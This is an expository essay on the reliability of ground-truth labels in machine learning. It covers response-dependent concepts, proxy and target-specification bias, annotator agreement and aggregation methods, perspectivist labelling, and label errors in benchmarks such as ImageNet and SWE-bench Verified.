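The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a way to test which type of concept one is dealing with. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, & self-knowledge*, a set of course notes, gives the form of what he calls a basic equation:

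p ⇔ for every person S (if conditions C hold, then S believes that p)

Here p might be "this comment is offensive", S a regular user of the forum where it appeared, and C the condition that S has read the whole thread attentively and knows the slang. For a forum, "most people" would probably be a better requirement than "every person". C needs real content, because if it only meant "whatever it takes for S to be right", the equation would hold trivially for everything, including wheat.

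A true equation of this form shows that the facts and people's beliefs match, but not why. When people measure a square tile carefully in good light, its shape leads them to believe that it is square. With a response-dependent concept, people's beliefs explain the facts instead. Wright's "order of determination" test concerns which of the two explains the other. Socrates raises the same kind of question in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

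Ásta (2010) argues in *Siding with euthyphro* that response-dependence can be more than a point about concepts or how people come to know things. Given certain assumptions, showing that a concept is response-dependent can support the conclusion that the property itself is conferred on things, much as the judges confer the prize.

Labels for response-dependent properties can still be wrong. Suppose a comment counts as offensive if more than half of a forum's regular users would find it offensive, and 60% would. A team picks three of those users at random and uses their majority answer as the reference label. Even if all three answer honestly and carefully, the chance that a majority says "offensive" is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, so the label has about a 35% chance of being wrong. Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Subjectivity and the "Ground Truth" Illusion in Data Annotation*,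 would rather map the diversity of people's responses than look for one right answer, but such a map can also be inaccurate if it leaves people out.

The kind of evidence that agreement provides depends on whether there is a fact for the labels to get right. Suppose every doctor in a hospital reads a scan as clear and a model flags a tumour. The model may be right, and a later biopsy could prove it. The doctors' agreement is evidence because doctors are usually good at spotting tumours, so it is weaker evidence if they all tend to miss the same kinds of tumour.

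Now suppose every regular user of the forum has read the thread and finds the comment harmless, and a model outputs "offensive". If the target is what those users find offensive, the model is wrong and no later test can vindicate it. A survey of some of the users is evidence in the way that a poll is evidence about an election, because it samples the opinions that decide the matter. It can mislead if the team asks too few people, asks the wrong people, or shows them the comment out of context. (Judgements of how similar two things are raise the same issue, since it isn't obvious whether they report a fact or make one.)

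All this depends on the target being response-dependent, and people can reasonably disagree about whether offensiveness is. A moderator may want to remove comments that people ought to find offensive, including a slur that no current user minds. On that view, all the users could be mistaken, and their votes are again only evidence of whether a comment is offensive.

### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for a target nobody observed. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats annotators' ratings of "toxic" comments as proxies for a broader idea of toxicity. Courts use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, and lenders use default as a proxy for creditworthiness.

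The best-known case comes from American health care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the study called this problem "label choice bias".

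A normal test wouldn't catch this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors easily and runs up $9,000 in bills in a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and runs up $4,000. The labels record these bills correctly, so a model that predicts both to the dollar gets a perfect test score, even though it sends the extra help to the first patient.

Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram to sort out how a proxy can go wrong. They write Y\* for the target that nobody observed and Y for the proxy in the data. The diagram also includes X, the information available to the model, Z, the information that only the human decision-maker has, and D, the decision. Arrows show which of these can affect which. For a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, Y\* could be whether the defendant would commit another crime, and Y whether the police arrest the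 defendant again. They identify five sources of bias:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y and Y\*. The police miss some crimes and arrest some innocent people, and may do so more often in some neighbourhoods.
- Intervention effects arise when the decision changes the outcome. If supervision keeps a defendant out of trouble, a clean record doesn't show that the defendant would have been low-risk without it.
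- Selective labels are outcomes that exist only after one decision. Nobody can see whether a defendant in jail would have reoffended on release.
- Selection bias arises when X or Z affected past decisions. If judges often refused bail to one group, the data contain few released members of that group.
- Confounding arises when something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome, such as a threat that the judge heard in court. Standard statistical corrections for past decisions can't fully remove its effect.

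Measurement error can affect any task. The other four matter only when the decision can affect the outcome, so they don't arise in an experiment where people guess the number of jellybeans in a picture.

The framework also divides model building into two steps. A measurement model estimates the target from the recorded data, and a prediction model then predicts that estimate for new cases. Developers can train the prediction model and score it on held-out data. They can't do this with the measurement model because they have no values of Y\* to compare its estimates with, so it has to rest on assumptions. Developers who simply adopt a convenient label are also making an assumption, that Y\* = Y.

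Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experimental studies of how people make decisions with a model's help and found that 66 treated the proxy and the target as the same. Those 66 also assumed that the person and the model had the same information and that decisions didn't affect outcomes. These assumptions are fine for jellybeans but are a weak basis for advice to courts or hospitals.

The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), makes the gap easier to see. You imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then ask what would still worry you. A perfect forecast of medical bills would not reduce the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

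### Correct labels for the wrong target

Tal argues that a gap often remains between the label and the target even when both are the same sort of thing and every label is correct. He calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the target as decision-makers define it and the labels that stand in for it. On this view, choosing a better label, such as a direct measure of how ill each patient is, would often not be enough to fix all this.

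His main example is from 1995, when Rich Caruana, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was helping to build models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The labels recorded which patients had died. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86, which means that if you picked one patient who died and one who survived at random, it would give the one who died a higher risk about 86% of the time. Guessing would do so half the time. Another program trained on the same data produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

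The doctors could explain this. They often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. Nobody had miscounted the deaths. But doctors deciding whom to admit wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care. Some invented death rates show how the records could reverse the answer:

| | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
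| Patients with asthma | 10% | 4% |
| Patients without asthma | 6% | 2% |

If all the patients with asthma go to intensive care and all the others get ordinary care, the records show death rates of 4% for those with asthma and 6% for the others. Asthma looks protective, although it raises the risk under either treatment. A hospital that used the model to set priorities would have sent home the patients who most needed a bed. More data from the same hospital wouldn't help, because its doctors would keep treating patients with asthma differently. An experiment that gave everyone ordinary care would reveal the added risk from asthma, but it would withhold intensive care from people who needed it.

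Tal compares this to keeping time. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom that no magnetic field, gravity or heat disturbs, and no laboratory has one. The world's best atomic clocks approximate it, and they tick at slightly different rates. So physicists estimate how far each clock departs from the definition, rather than declaring one clock correct and scoring the others against it. For instance, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate the rate the clock would have at zero density. They also report the remaining uncertainty. Tal would like developers to treat labels the same way, as approximations whose distance from the target someone has to estimate.

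He considers the reply that machine learning is only supposed to find patterns in the actual world, so a model that matches good labels is accurate. He answers that this confuses the labels with the target they stand in for. His answer is convincing for treatment decisions, but it doesn't cover every use. A hospital manager who wants to forecast next winter's deaths under current practice needs the actual death rates, and Caruana's labels were the right ones for that purpose.

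Correcting the bias also requires someone to define "the same care". In the invented table, asthma adds four percentage points to the risk under ordinary care and two under intensive care. Both differences are facts about the patients, but the doctors have to decide which one is relevant to their decision. Tal notes that patients, doctors, insurers and administrators may specify the target differently, and he recommends consulting all of them about what the prediction is for.

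## What does disagreement among annotators show?

Disagreement among annotators shows that at least one of them is wrong if the item has only one right answer, but they may all be right if several answers are reasonable. A team can seldom tell which is the case from the answers alone, so it has to make an assumption when it combines them into one reference label. Statisticians have good methods for combining answers when only one is right, but these give misleading results when annotators make the same mistakes.

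### One comment, five answers

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 58,009 comments from the discussion site Reddit, built for training models to recognise emotions. One comment is "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Three annotators read each comment and chose the emotions they thought the writer was expressing, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". If no two chose the same emotion, two more people read the comment. The team then dropped every label that only one person had chosen.

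Kucharski looked up the raw answers for the September comment. One annotator chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third approval and desire, a fourth admiration, and the fifth gratitude. Only "approval" had two votes, so it became the reference label, although three of the five annotators hadn't chosen it.

That label is the only emotion that more than one person chose. It leaves out the other six emotions, and the fact that all five people seem to have thought the writer was pleased about something. It also doesn't show how few people chose it. With three annotators, two votes are a majority. A comment gets five annotators only when the first three have nothing in common, and two votes are still enough. The comments that people found hardest can therefore end up with the labels that the smallest share of annotators chose.

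At least two annotators agreed on an emotion for about 94% of the comments. The team excluded the remaining 4,000 or so when it trained its own model, but released every annotator's answers for all the comments because it thought the difficult ones were worth studying.

The model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.46. Kucharski scored the annotators against the same consensus labels and found that the model scored higher than 87% of them. The model had learned from tens of thousands of labels that had passed the two-vote rule, while the annotators were giving their own opinions, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understood emotions better than they did. Kucharski concludes that at best it had learned the team's aggregation rule.

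### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest form of aggregation is majority vote, which takes the answer that more than half the annotators gave. Teams often report how far their annotators agreed as evidence that the resulting labels are good. Raw agreement can be flattering, though, when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments:

| | B: offensive | B: not offensive | Total |
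|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not offensive | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments. But each of them calls 10% of the comments offensive, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

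If each annotator had called half the comments offensive and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. The lower figure is a good reason for caution here, because they agreed on only five of the 15 comments that at least one of them called offensive.

High agreement still doesn't show that the annotators are accurate, because neither the table nor the formula depends on which comments really are offensive. If each comment has one right answer, exactly one annotator is right about each of the 10 comments on which they differ, and they are either both right or both wrong about each of the other 90. Their disagreements therefore limit their average accuracy to 95%, but it could be as low as 5% despite their high agreement.

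A team can also produce agreement by telling annotators what to answer. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe guidelines from 2002 for labelling the relations that sentences express. Annotators were told to assume that geographic relations are static. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Under the guidelines, the correct label was that she was located in the capital. Annotators who followed this rule would agree perfectly, though on a plain reading of the sentence she had left.

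### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Majority vote counts every annotator equally. Giving more weight to the more accurate annotators would be better, but identifying them seems to require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a method that doesn't need those answers. They developed it for patient records, where nobody knows the patient's "true" response.

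Their model assumes that each item has one true label, and that each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each answer when a particular label is true. A computer can start with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and use it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

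A simple case shows why the answers alone can be enough. Suppose there are two possible labels, each annotator is equally accurate on both, and they make their mistakes independently. Two annotators with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a tidier equation:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

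The quantity 2a − 1 is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right, so it is a kind of skill score. Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, agree at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Each number in the last column is the product of two people's skill scores. If you multiply the two that involve Ana and divide by the one that doesn't, Ben's and Cleo's scores cancel and leave the square of Ana's, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her score is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.9. Ben's score is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so his accuracy is 0.8, and Cleo's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so hers is 0.7. (Two annotators wouldn't be enough, because one equation can't fix two unknown accuracies.)

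These estimates change what we should conclude from a split vote. Suppose the two labels are equally common, Ana answers "offensive", and Ben and Cleo answer "not offensive". The probability of those answers is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the comment is offensive, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it isn't. The chance that it is offensive is therefore 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056), or about 49%. Majority vote would record only "not offensive", even though the two labels are almost equally likely.

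### When annotators share mistakes

Ana's squared score of 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. If the three accuracies were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the agreement rates would be the same, because people who are usually wrong about a two-way question agree as often as people who are usually right. The method therefore needs the assumption that annotators do better than chance, which is normally safe but comes from outside the data.

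Independence is a more demanding assumption. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time and Cleo 70%, and Ben copies Cleo. Ben and Cleo agree on everything, and each agrees with Ana on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66% of the comments. Because Ben and Cleo make the same mistakes, the formula gives them an accuracy of 100% and gives Ana, the best annotator, 66%.

Perfect agreement might make someone suspicious, but a mistake that everyone only tends to make is harder to notice. Suppose 20% of the comments are sarcastic and mean the opposite of what they appear to mean. All three annotators judge by the apparent meaning, which they identify correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether or not a comment is sarcastic. They agree with one another as often as before, so the formula again gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But Ana's real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and by the same calculation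 Ben's is 68% and Cleo's is 62%. Hiring more people who miss sarcasm would only give a more precise estimate of how well they all identify the apparent meaning.

### Disagreement as information

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true label. Aroyo and Welty think this assumption is wrong for questions of meaning, and that disagreement is often informative. In their experiments, people read medical sentences and chose the relation that each expressed between two terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence described how people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War. The answers for antibiotics and typhus in that sentence were a mix of "treats" and "prevents".

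The split shows that the DDT sentence is a poor example of either relation. Aroyo and Welty measure this with a clarity score, essentially the number of votes for the most popular relation divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. If 12 people all choose "treats", the score is 12/√144 = 1. If six choose "treats" and six choose "prevents", it is 6/√72, or about 0.71. They then give unclear sentences less weight in training and testing. The method needs many annotators, since the pattern of answers stabilized only at about 15 per sentence. Most projects show more than 90% of their examples to only one annotator.

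They also compared the crowd with medical experts and found similar overall accuracy, 81% for the crowd and 79% for the experts. The experts more often marked relations that they knew to be true but the sentence didn't express. For example, they marked haemophilia as a cause of haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease, in a sentence that mentioned only a "relationship" between the two.

Aroyo and Welty conclude that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. Their evidence doesn't support that strong a claim. A sentence may be vague about whether antibiotics treat typhus, but whether they do is still a matter of fact. The experts also could not have been mistaken about the sentence unless there was a fact about what it expresses.

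A narrower version of the idea seems much more convincing. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences in annotation. She prefers it to "disagreement" because that word implies that the answers can't all be right. She accepts a single label for whether a picture contains a bird. But if someone asks "Everything ok?" and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators can reasonably differ over whether that means yes or no.

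Plank wants dataset creators to release every annotator's answers, and researchers to test models against the spread of answers as well as the most common one. Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment toxic. One model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99. Both are correct if the reference label is "toxic". If you average the log loss over the annotators' answers, the first model scores −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67. The second scores about 1.85, which is much worse, because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to the answer that 40% of annotators chose. Plank found that most papers with new methods for learning from variation still tested them against single labels.

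In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) turn this into a general programme they call data perspectivism. In its weak form, a team collects many people's answers but still reduces them to one label per item. In its strong form, the team keeps all the answers through training and testing. Basile and colleagues hope this will stop models from presenting the majority's opinion as objective advice. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) similarly blame annotation practices for a "consensus trap".

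Basile and colleagues extend perspectivism to medicine, where agreement can be surprisingly low; they cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. Keeping every doctor's answer makes sense there too, because a split shows the next doctor that the case is difficult, and because the real experts may be in the minority. The reason differs from the one for an ambiguous reply about an agent, since pathologists who disagree about a tumour can't all be right. A model that perfectly reproduces their split therefore also reproduces some errors.

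The approach also has drawbacks, as Basile and colleagues acknowledge. It needs more annotators, which is expensive when they are doctors, and standard training methods are designed for one label per item. They recommend at least 12 annotators for a yes-or-no question, so that a majority can be statistically significant. With only three annotators, all three would agree a quarter of the time even if each answered by tossing a coin.

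### Telling variation from error

Some disagreement is plain error. People misread sentences, get bored and click the wrong button. Plank counts slips of attention as errors and calls separating them from signal an important challenge, and Basile and colleagues list the same problem as unsolved. Aroyo and Welty label annotators "low quality" if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. That is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it would also catch someone who was the only annotator to recognize that a sentence was sarcastic.

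In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to give reasons for their labels. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one statement follows from another ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). Suppose they must decide whether "He did not finish the exam" follows from "He finished most of the exam". One person might choose entailment, because "most" suggests "not all". Another might choose neutral, because someone who finished all of the exam also finished most of it. Both reasons are valid, but someone who chooses contradiction after overlooking the word "not" has made an error.

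Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a difference between annotators' labels as variation if the reasons behind it are valid, and as an error if they are not. In their study, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote 1,933 explanations. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and its explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written what. Of the automatic systems tested, GPT-4 was the best at finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

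This is better evidence than a vote count, because a lone annotator with a good reason can win the others over. But it still relies on the same four people's judgement. If they share a misunderstanding, they will presumably find one another's explanations of it convincing.

### One shared truth or several?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from survey research and psychology to split disagreement into its sources. They model annotator i's tendency to label item j correctly on occasion t as a sum:

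tendency = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ stands for the item's true label and βⱼ for its difficulty. For example, the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is difficult for everyone because it is unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. ρᵢ stands for the annotator's lasting habits and abilities, such as a lack of medical training that leads to repeated mistakes about medical claims. σᵢⱼₜ stands for situational noise, such as tiredness. A standard formula then converts the sum into the probability that the annotator gives the correct label.

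All this assumes one true label per item. To allow for individual truths, Chew and colleagues add to μⱼ a term δᵢⱼ that represents a stable difference in how annotator i understands item j. Someone who takes offence easily can then label an item differently from everyone else without making an error by their own standard.

They applied both versions to the VariErr data. For a shared truth, they took the label with the most "makes sense" judgements as correct and counted any other label as an error. For individual truths, they counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it.

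| | Shared truth | Individual truths |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between items (standard deviation) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Spread between annotators (standard deviation) | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Odds of error on ambiguous items, relative to others | 9.05 times | 0.68 times |

The spreads are on a logarithmic scale, so with a shared truth, an item one standard deviation harder than average had about twice the odds of an error (e^0.74 ≈ 2.1). With individual truths, the item hardly mattered, but an annotator one standard deviation above average had about 3.3 times the odds of rejecting their own work.

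Part of this contrast probably comes from the definitions. Comparing people with the group shows which items split the group, while comparing people with themselves reflects how self-critical each person is. The ninefold effect of ambiguity also needs careful interpretation, because Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. Such items are bound to have more departures from any single label. The researchers acknowledge that their measure describes where errors cluster and doesn't show that ambiguity causes them.

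The evidence for situational noise is weaker still. Chew and colleagues scored each annotation by two rules, one of which took the explanation into account, and treated the two scores as if they came from separate occasions. Nobody labelled the same item twice, so the standard deviation of 0.22 between "trials" can't show that anyone was tired or distracted.

One test for choosing between a single shared truth and individual truths needs no correct labels. It models the probability that one person accepts another's label and explanation, and estimates how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from the people. If most of it comes from the items, some items are confusing but people otherwise judge alike, which fits one shared truth. If most of it comes from the people, especially from particular pairs who keep accepting or rejecting each other's answers, individual truths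 fit better.

In the VariErr data, the variance was 1.16 for the judge, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pair of judge and labeller, and 0.02 for the labeller. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but the numbers look more mixed. In their ideal pattern for individual truths, the variance for labellers and pairs is far above the variance for items, and here it was far below. The judge was the largest source of variance, which may only mean that some of the four annotators judged more strictly than others. The 16 pairs also include each annotator paired with themselves, so some of the pair effect could come from people favouring their own explanations.

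Chew and colleagues are cautious about the pairs too. Two people might agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, so the researchers call the result evidence toward human label variation, not proof. Their study also covered only one task and four annotators, and they recommend that future projects collect repeated judgements and record annotators' backgrounds.

The test still seems useful, because the two kinds of truth call for different remedies. If the disagreement comes from the items, a team should rewrite its instructions and clarify the confusing items. If people differ in stable and defensible ways, the team should keep their separate answers and score models against the distribution of those answers. The September comment has five answers, too few to estimate that distribution well, judging by Aroyo and Welty's figure of 15. Even a good estimate would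 describe how readers understood the comment, whereas Demszky and colleagues had asked what the writer was expressing.

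## What happens to a score when the reference is wrong?

A model loses credit when it is right and the reference label is wrong, and gains credit when it gives the same wrong answer as the reference. If the model's errors are independent of the errors in the reference, the effect is easy to calculate and better models still score higher, but if the two share errors, a worse model can outscore a perfect one. Auditors have found many wrong references in popular tests, including in 42% of the problems in a leading mathematics benchmark.

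### The score on a yes-or-no task

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions with one right answer each, such as whether a lump is malignant. Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of questions on which it is right about the fact, and let r be the share on which the reference label is right. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the score is the same as the agreement rate between two annotators:

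observed score = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

With a reference that is right 95% of the time, this gives:

| True accuracy of the model | Both right | Both wrong | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 97% | 92.15% | 0.15% | 92.3% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |

A perfect model loses five points because it fails every question with a wrong label. The 97% model loses nearly as much, and gets back only 0.15 points from questions where its mistakes and the reference's happen to coincide. (When there are hundreds of possible labels, two wrong answers rarely match, so the score is close to ar.)

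For r = 0.95 the formula simplifies to 0.9a + 0.05. Each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.9 points to the score, so the ranking of models doesn't change. Anyone who knows r can also calculate the true accuracy from the score. A score of 0.923, for example, gives (0.923 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.97. Medical statisticians use corrections of this kind. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a gold standard, lists seven methods for cases where the reference's error rates are known. When the labels come from several annotators, a method such as Dawid and Skene's can estimate the error rates, if the annotators don't share mistakes.

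A bigger test labelled in the same way doesn't fix the problem, because the perfect model's score would stay near 95% and vary less by chance. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score by itself measures, at best, performance on a particular dataset and learning problem.

### When the model and the reference share mistakes

Independence is often a poor assumption, because developers usually train a model on labels from the same process that produced the test labels. Let c be the share of questions on which the model and the reference are both wrong. The score is then:

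observed score = a + r − 1 + 2c

A model that repeats every mistake in the reference and makes no others has a true accuracy of 95%. With r at 0.95 and c at 0.05, it scores 100%, five points above the perfect model. The 97% model could score anywhere from 92%, if it shares none of its mistakes with the reference, to 98%, if it shares them all.

A wrong reference distorts a comparison between two models most when only one of them makes the same mistakes as the reference. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations that compared two medical tests against an imperfect reference. The bias in the estimated difference between the tests was fairly small in realistic settings. It was large only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's errors were not. Comparing two models trained on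 the same labels is therefore probably safer than comparing one of them with a model trained on something else.

### Models that are better than their reference

A model can become more accurate than the annotators it learned from if their mistakes are random. If annotators mislabel one cat photograph in 20 at random, "cat" is still the most common label for photographs of cats, and a model that learns the most common label avoids the annotators' mistakes. If they all mislabel the same kind of cat, the most common label for it is wrong and the model learns the mistake. The researcher who complained that his model could not score higher than the doctor who labelled the images was right, but the model could still have been more accurate than the doctor.

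When 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, so a model that scores 96% must be matching some of the wrong labels. Near that level, a rise in the score may mean that a model has become better at the task or better at predicting the annotators' mistakes, and the test can't show which.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found a case of models becoming more accurate than their reference labels. They relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images that most researchers use for testing, which originally had one label each. A group of models proposed candidate labels to consider alongside the original. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged which candidates were present, and the researchers used Dawid and Skene's method to combine their answers. They checked the procedure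 against 256 images labelled by five computer vision experts. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's new labels.

| | Match with original labels | Match with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| The original labels | 100% | 90.02% |
| NoisyStudent-L2 | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |

Two models, BiT-L and NoisyStudent, scored only half a point higher on the new labels than the original labels did, yet they appear to be about 12% wrong if the original labels are taken as correct. BiT-L had helped to propose the candidate labels, but NoisyStudent had not, and it did just as well.

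Beyer and colleagues also found signs that the best models had learned the quirks of the labelling. Most ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes too. A model that picked one of the right answers at random would match the original label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time, so it must have learned clues about which right answer ImageNet's makers had recorded. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half.

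### Errors in ten test sets

Because relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used models to choose which labels people should check. They flagged an item if a model gave its recorded label a low probability compared with some other label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets, and the team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. Across ten widely used test sets, the team estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to about 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw, with ImageNet at about 6%.

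Correcting these errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it changed the ranking dramatically on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large model, came first on these images with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning systematic label errors. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if such images rose from about 3% to 9% of the test set.

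How the team chose these images probably explains part of the reversal. An image was included only if ResNet-50's probabilities pointed to a label other than the recorded one and the workers accepted that alternative. ResNet-50 was therefore bound to score badly on the original labels and well on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a smaller version of the same design, was likely to benefit too.

The team also had experts check its method by reviewing 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. The experts spent about 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' five. At least two experts looked at every image, and they discussed the 23% on which they disagreed. They found label errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the dataset was unflagged, the errors in unflagged images alone would affect about 14% of it. The team concluded that the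 true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch and put the label error rate at about 12%. The 20% estimate is less at odds with this than it looks, because it includes images where the original label is right but another label also applies. Without these, it would fall to roughly 9%. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the images have more than one valid label.

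Their results also fit the idea that models share mistakes with the labels they learned from. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that can read images, went from 72.5% on the original labels to 77.6% on the new ones. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, stayed at about 91%. EVA-02 is far better overall, but on the 2,763 images with a single new label that contradicts the old one, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%. (The annotators could see other models' predictions, which may have influenced the new labels.)

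The seven annotators had training, regular feedback and sets of control images, but they still missed things. When the model GPT-4o disagreed with them on a set of difficult images, they accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. They are now reviewing the images a second time. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can label a dataset this large properly in one pass, because annotators discover many of the problems only while labelling.

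### Coding tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming ability, has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report in an open-source project. A model reads the report and the code and writes a fix. The reference is a set of hidden tests, small programs that the project's developers wrote to go with their own fix, and the model's fix has to pass them. These tests can reject a good fix or accept a bad one.

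OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, selected these problems in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three engineers had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

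In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that the model had no way to determine. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for additional features. One of these problems describes a single bug, but its tests cover three that the developers had fixed together. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

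OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, which would leave them less than three points short of a perfect programmer's score if all their successes were on sound problems.

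OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, apparently because its training data had included the release notes. GPT-5.2 got credit here for matching a flawed reference, as would a model that repeated every annotator's mistake. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

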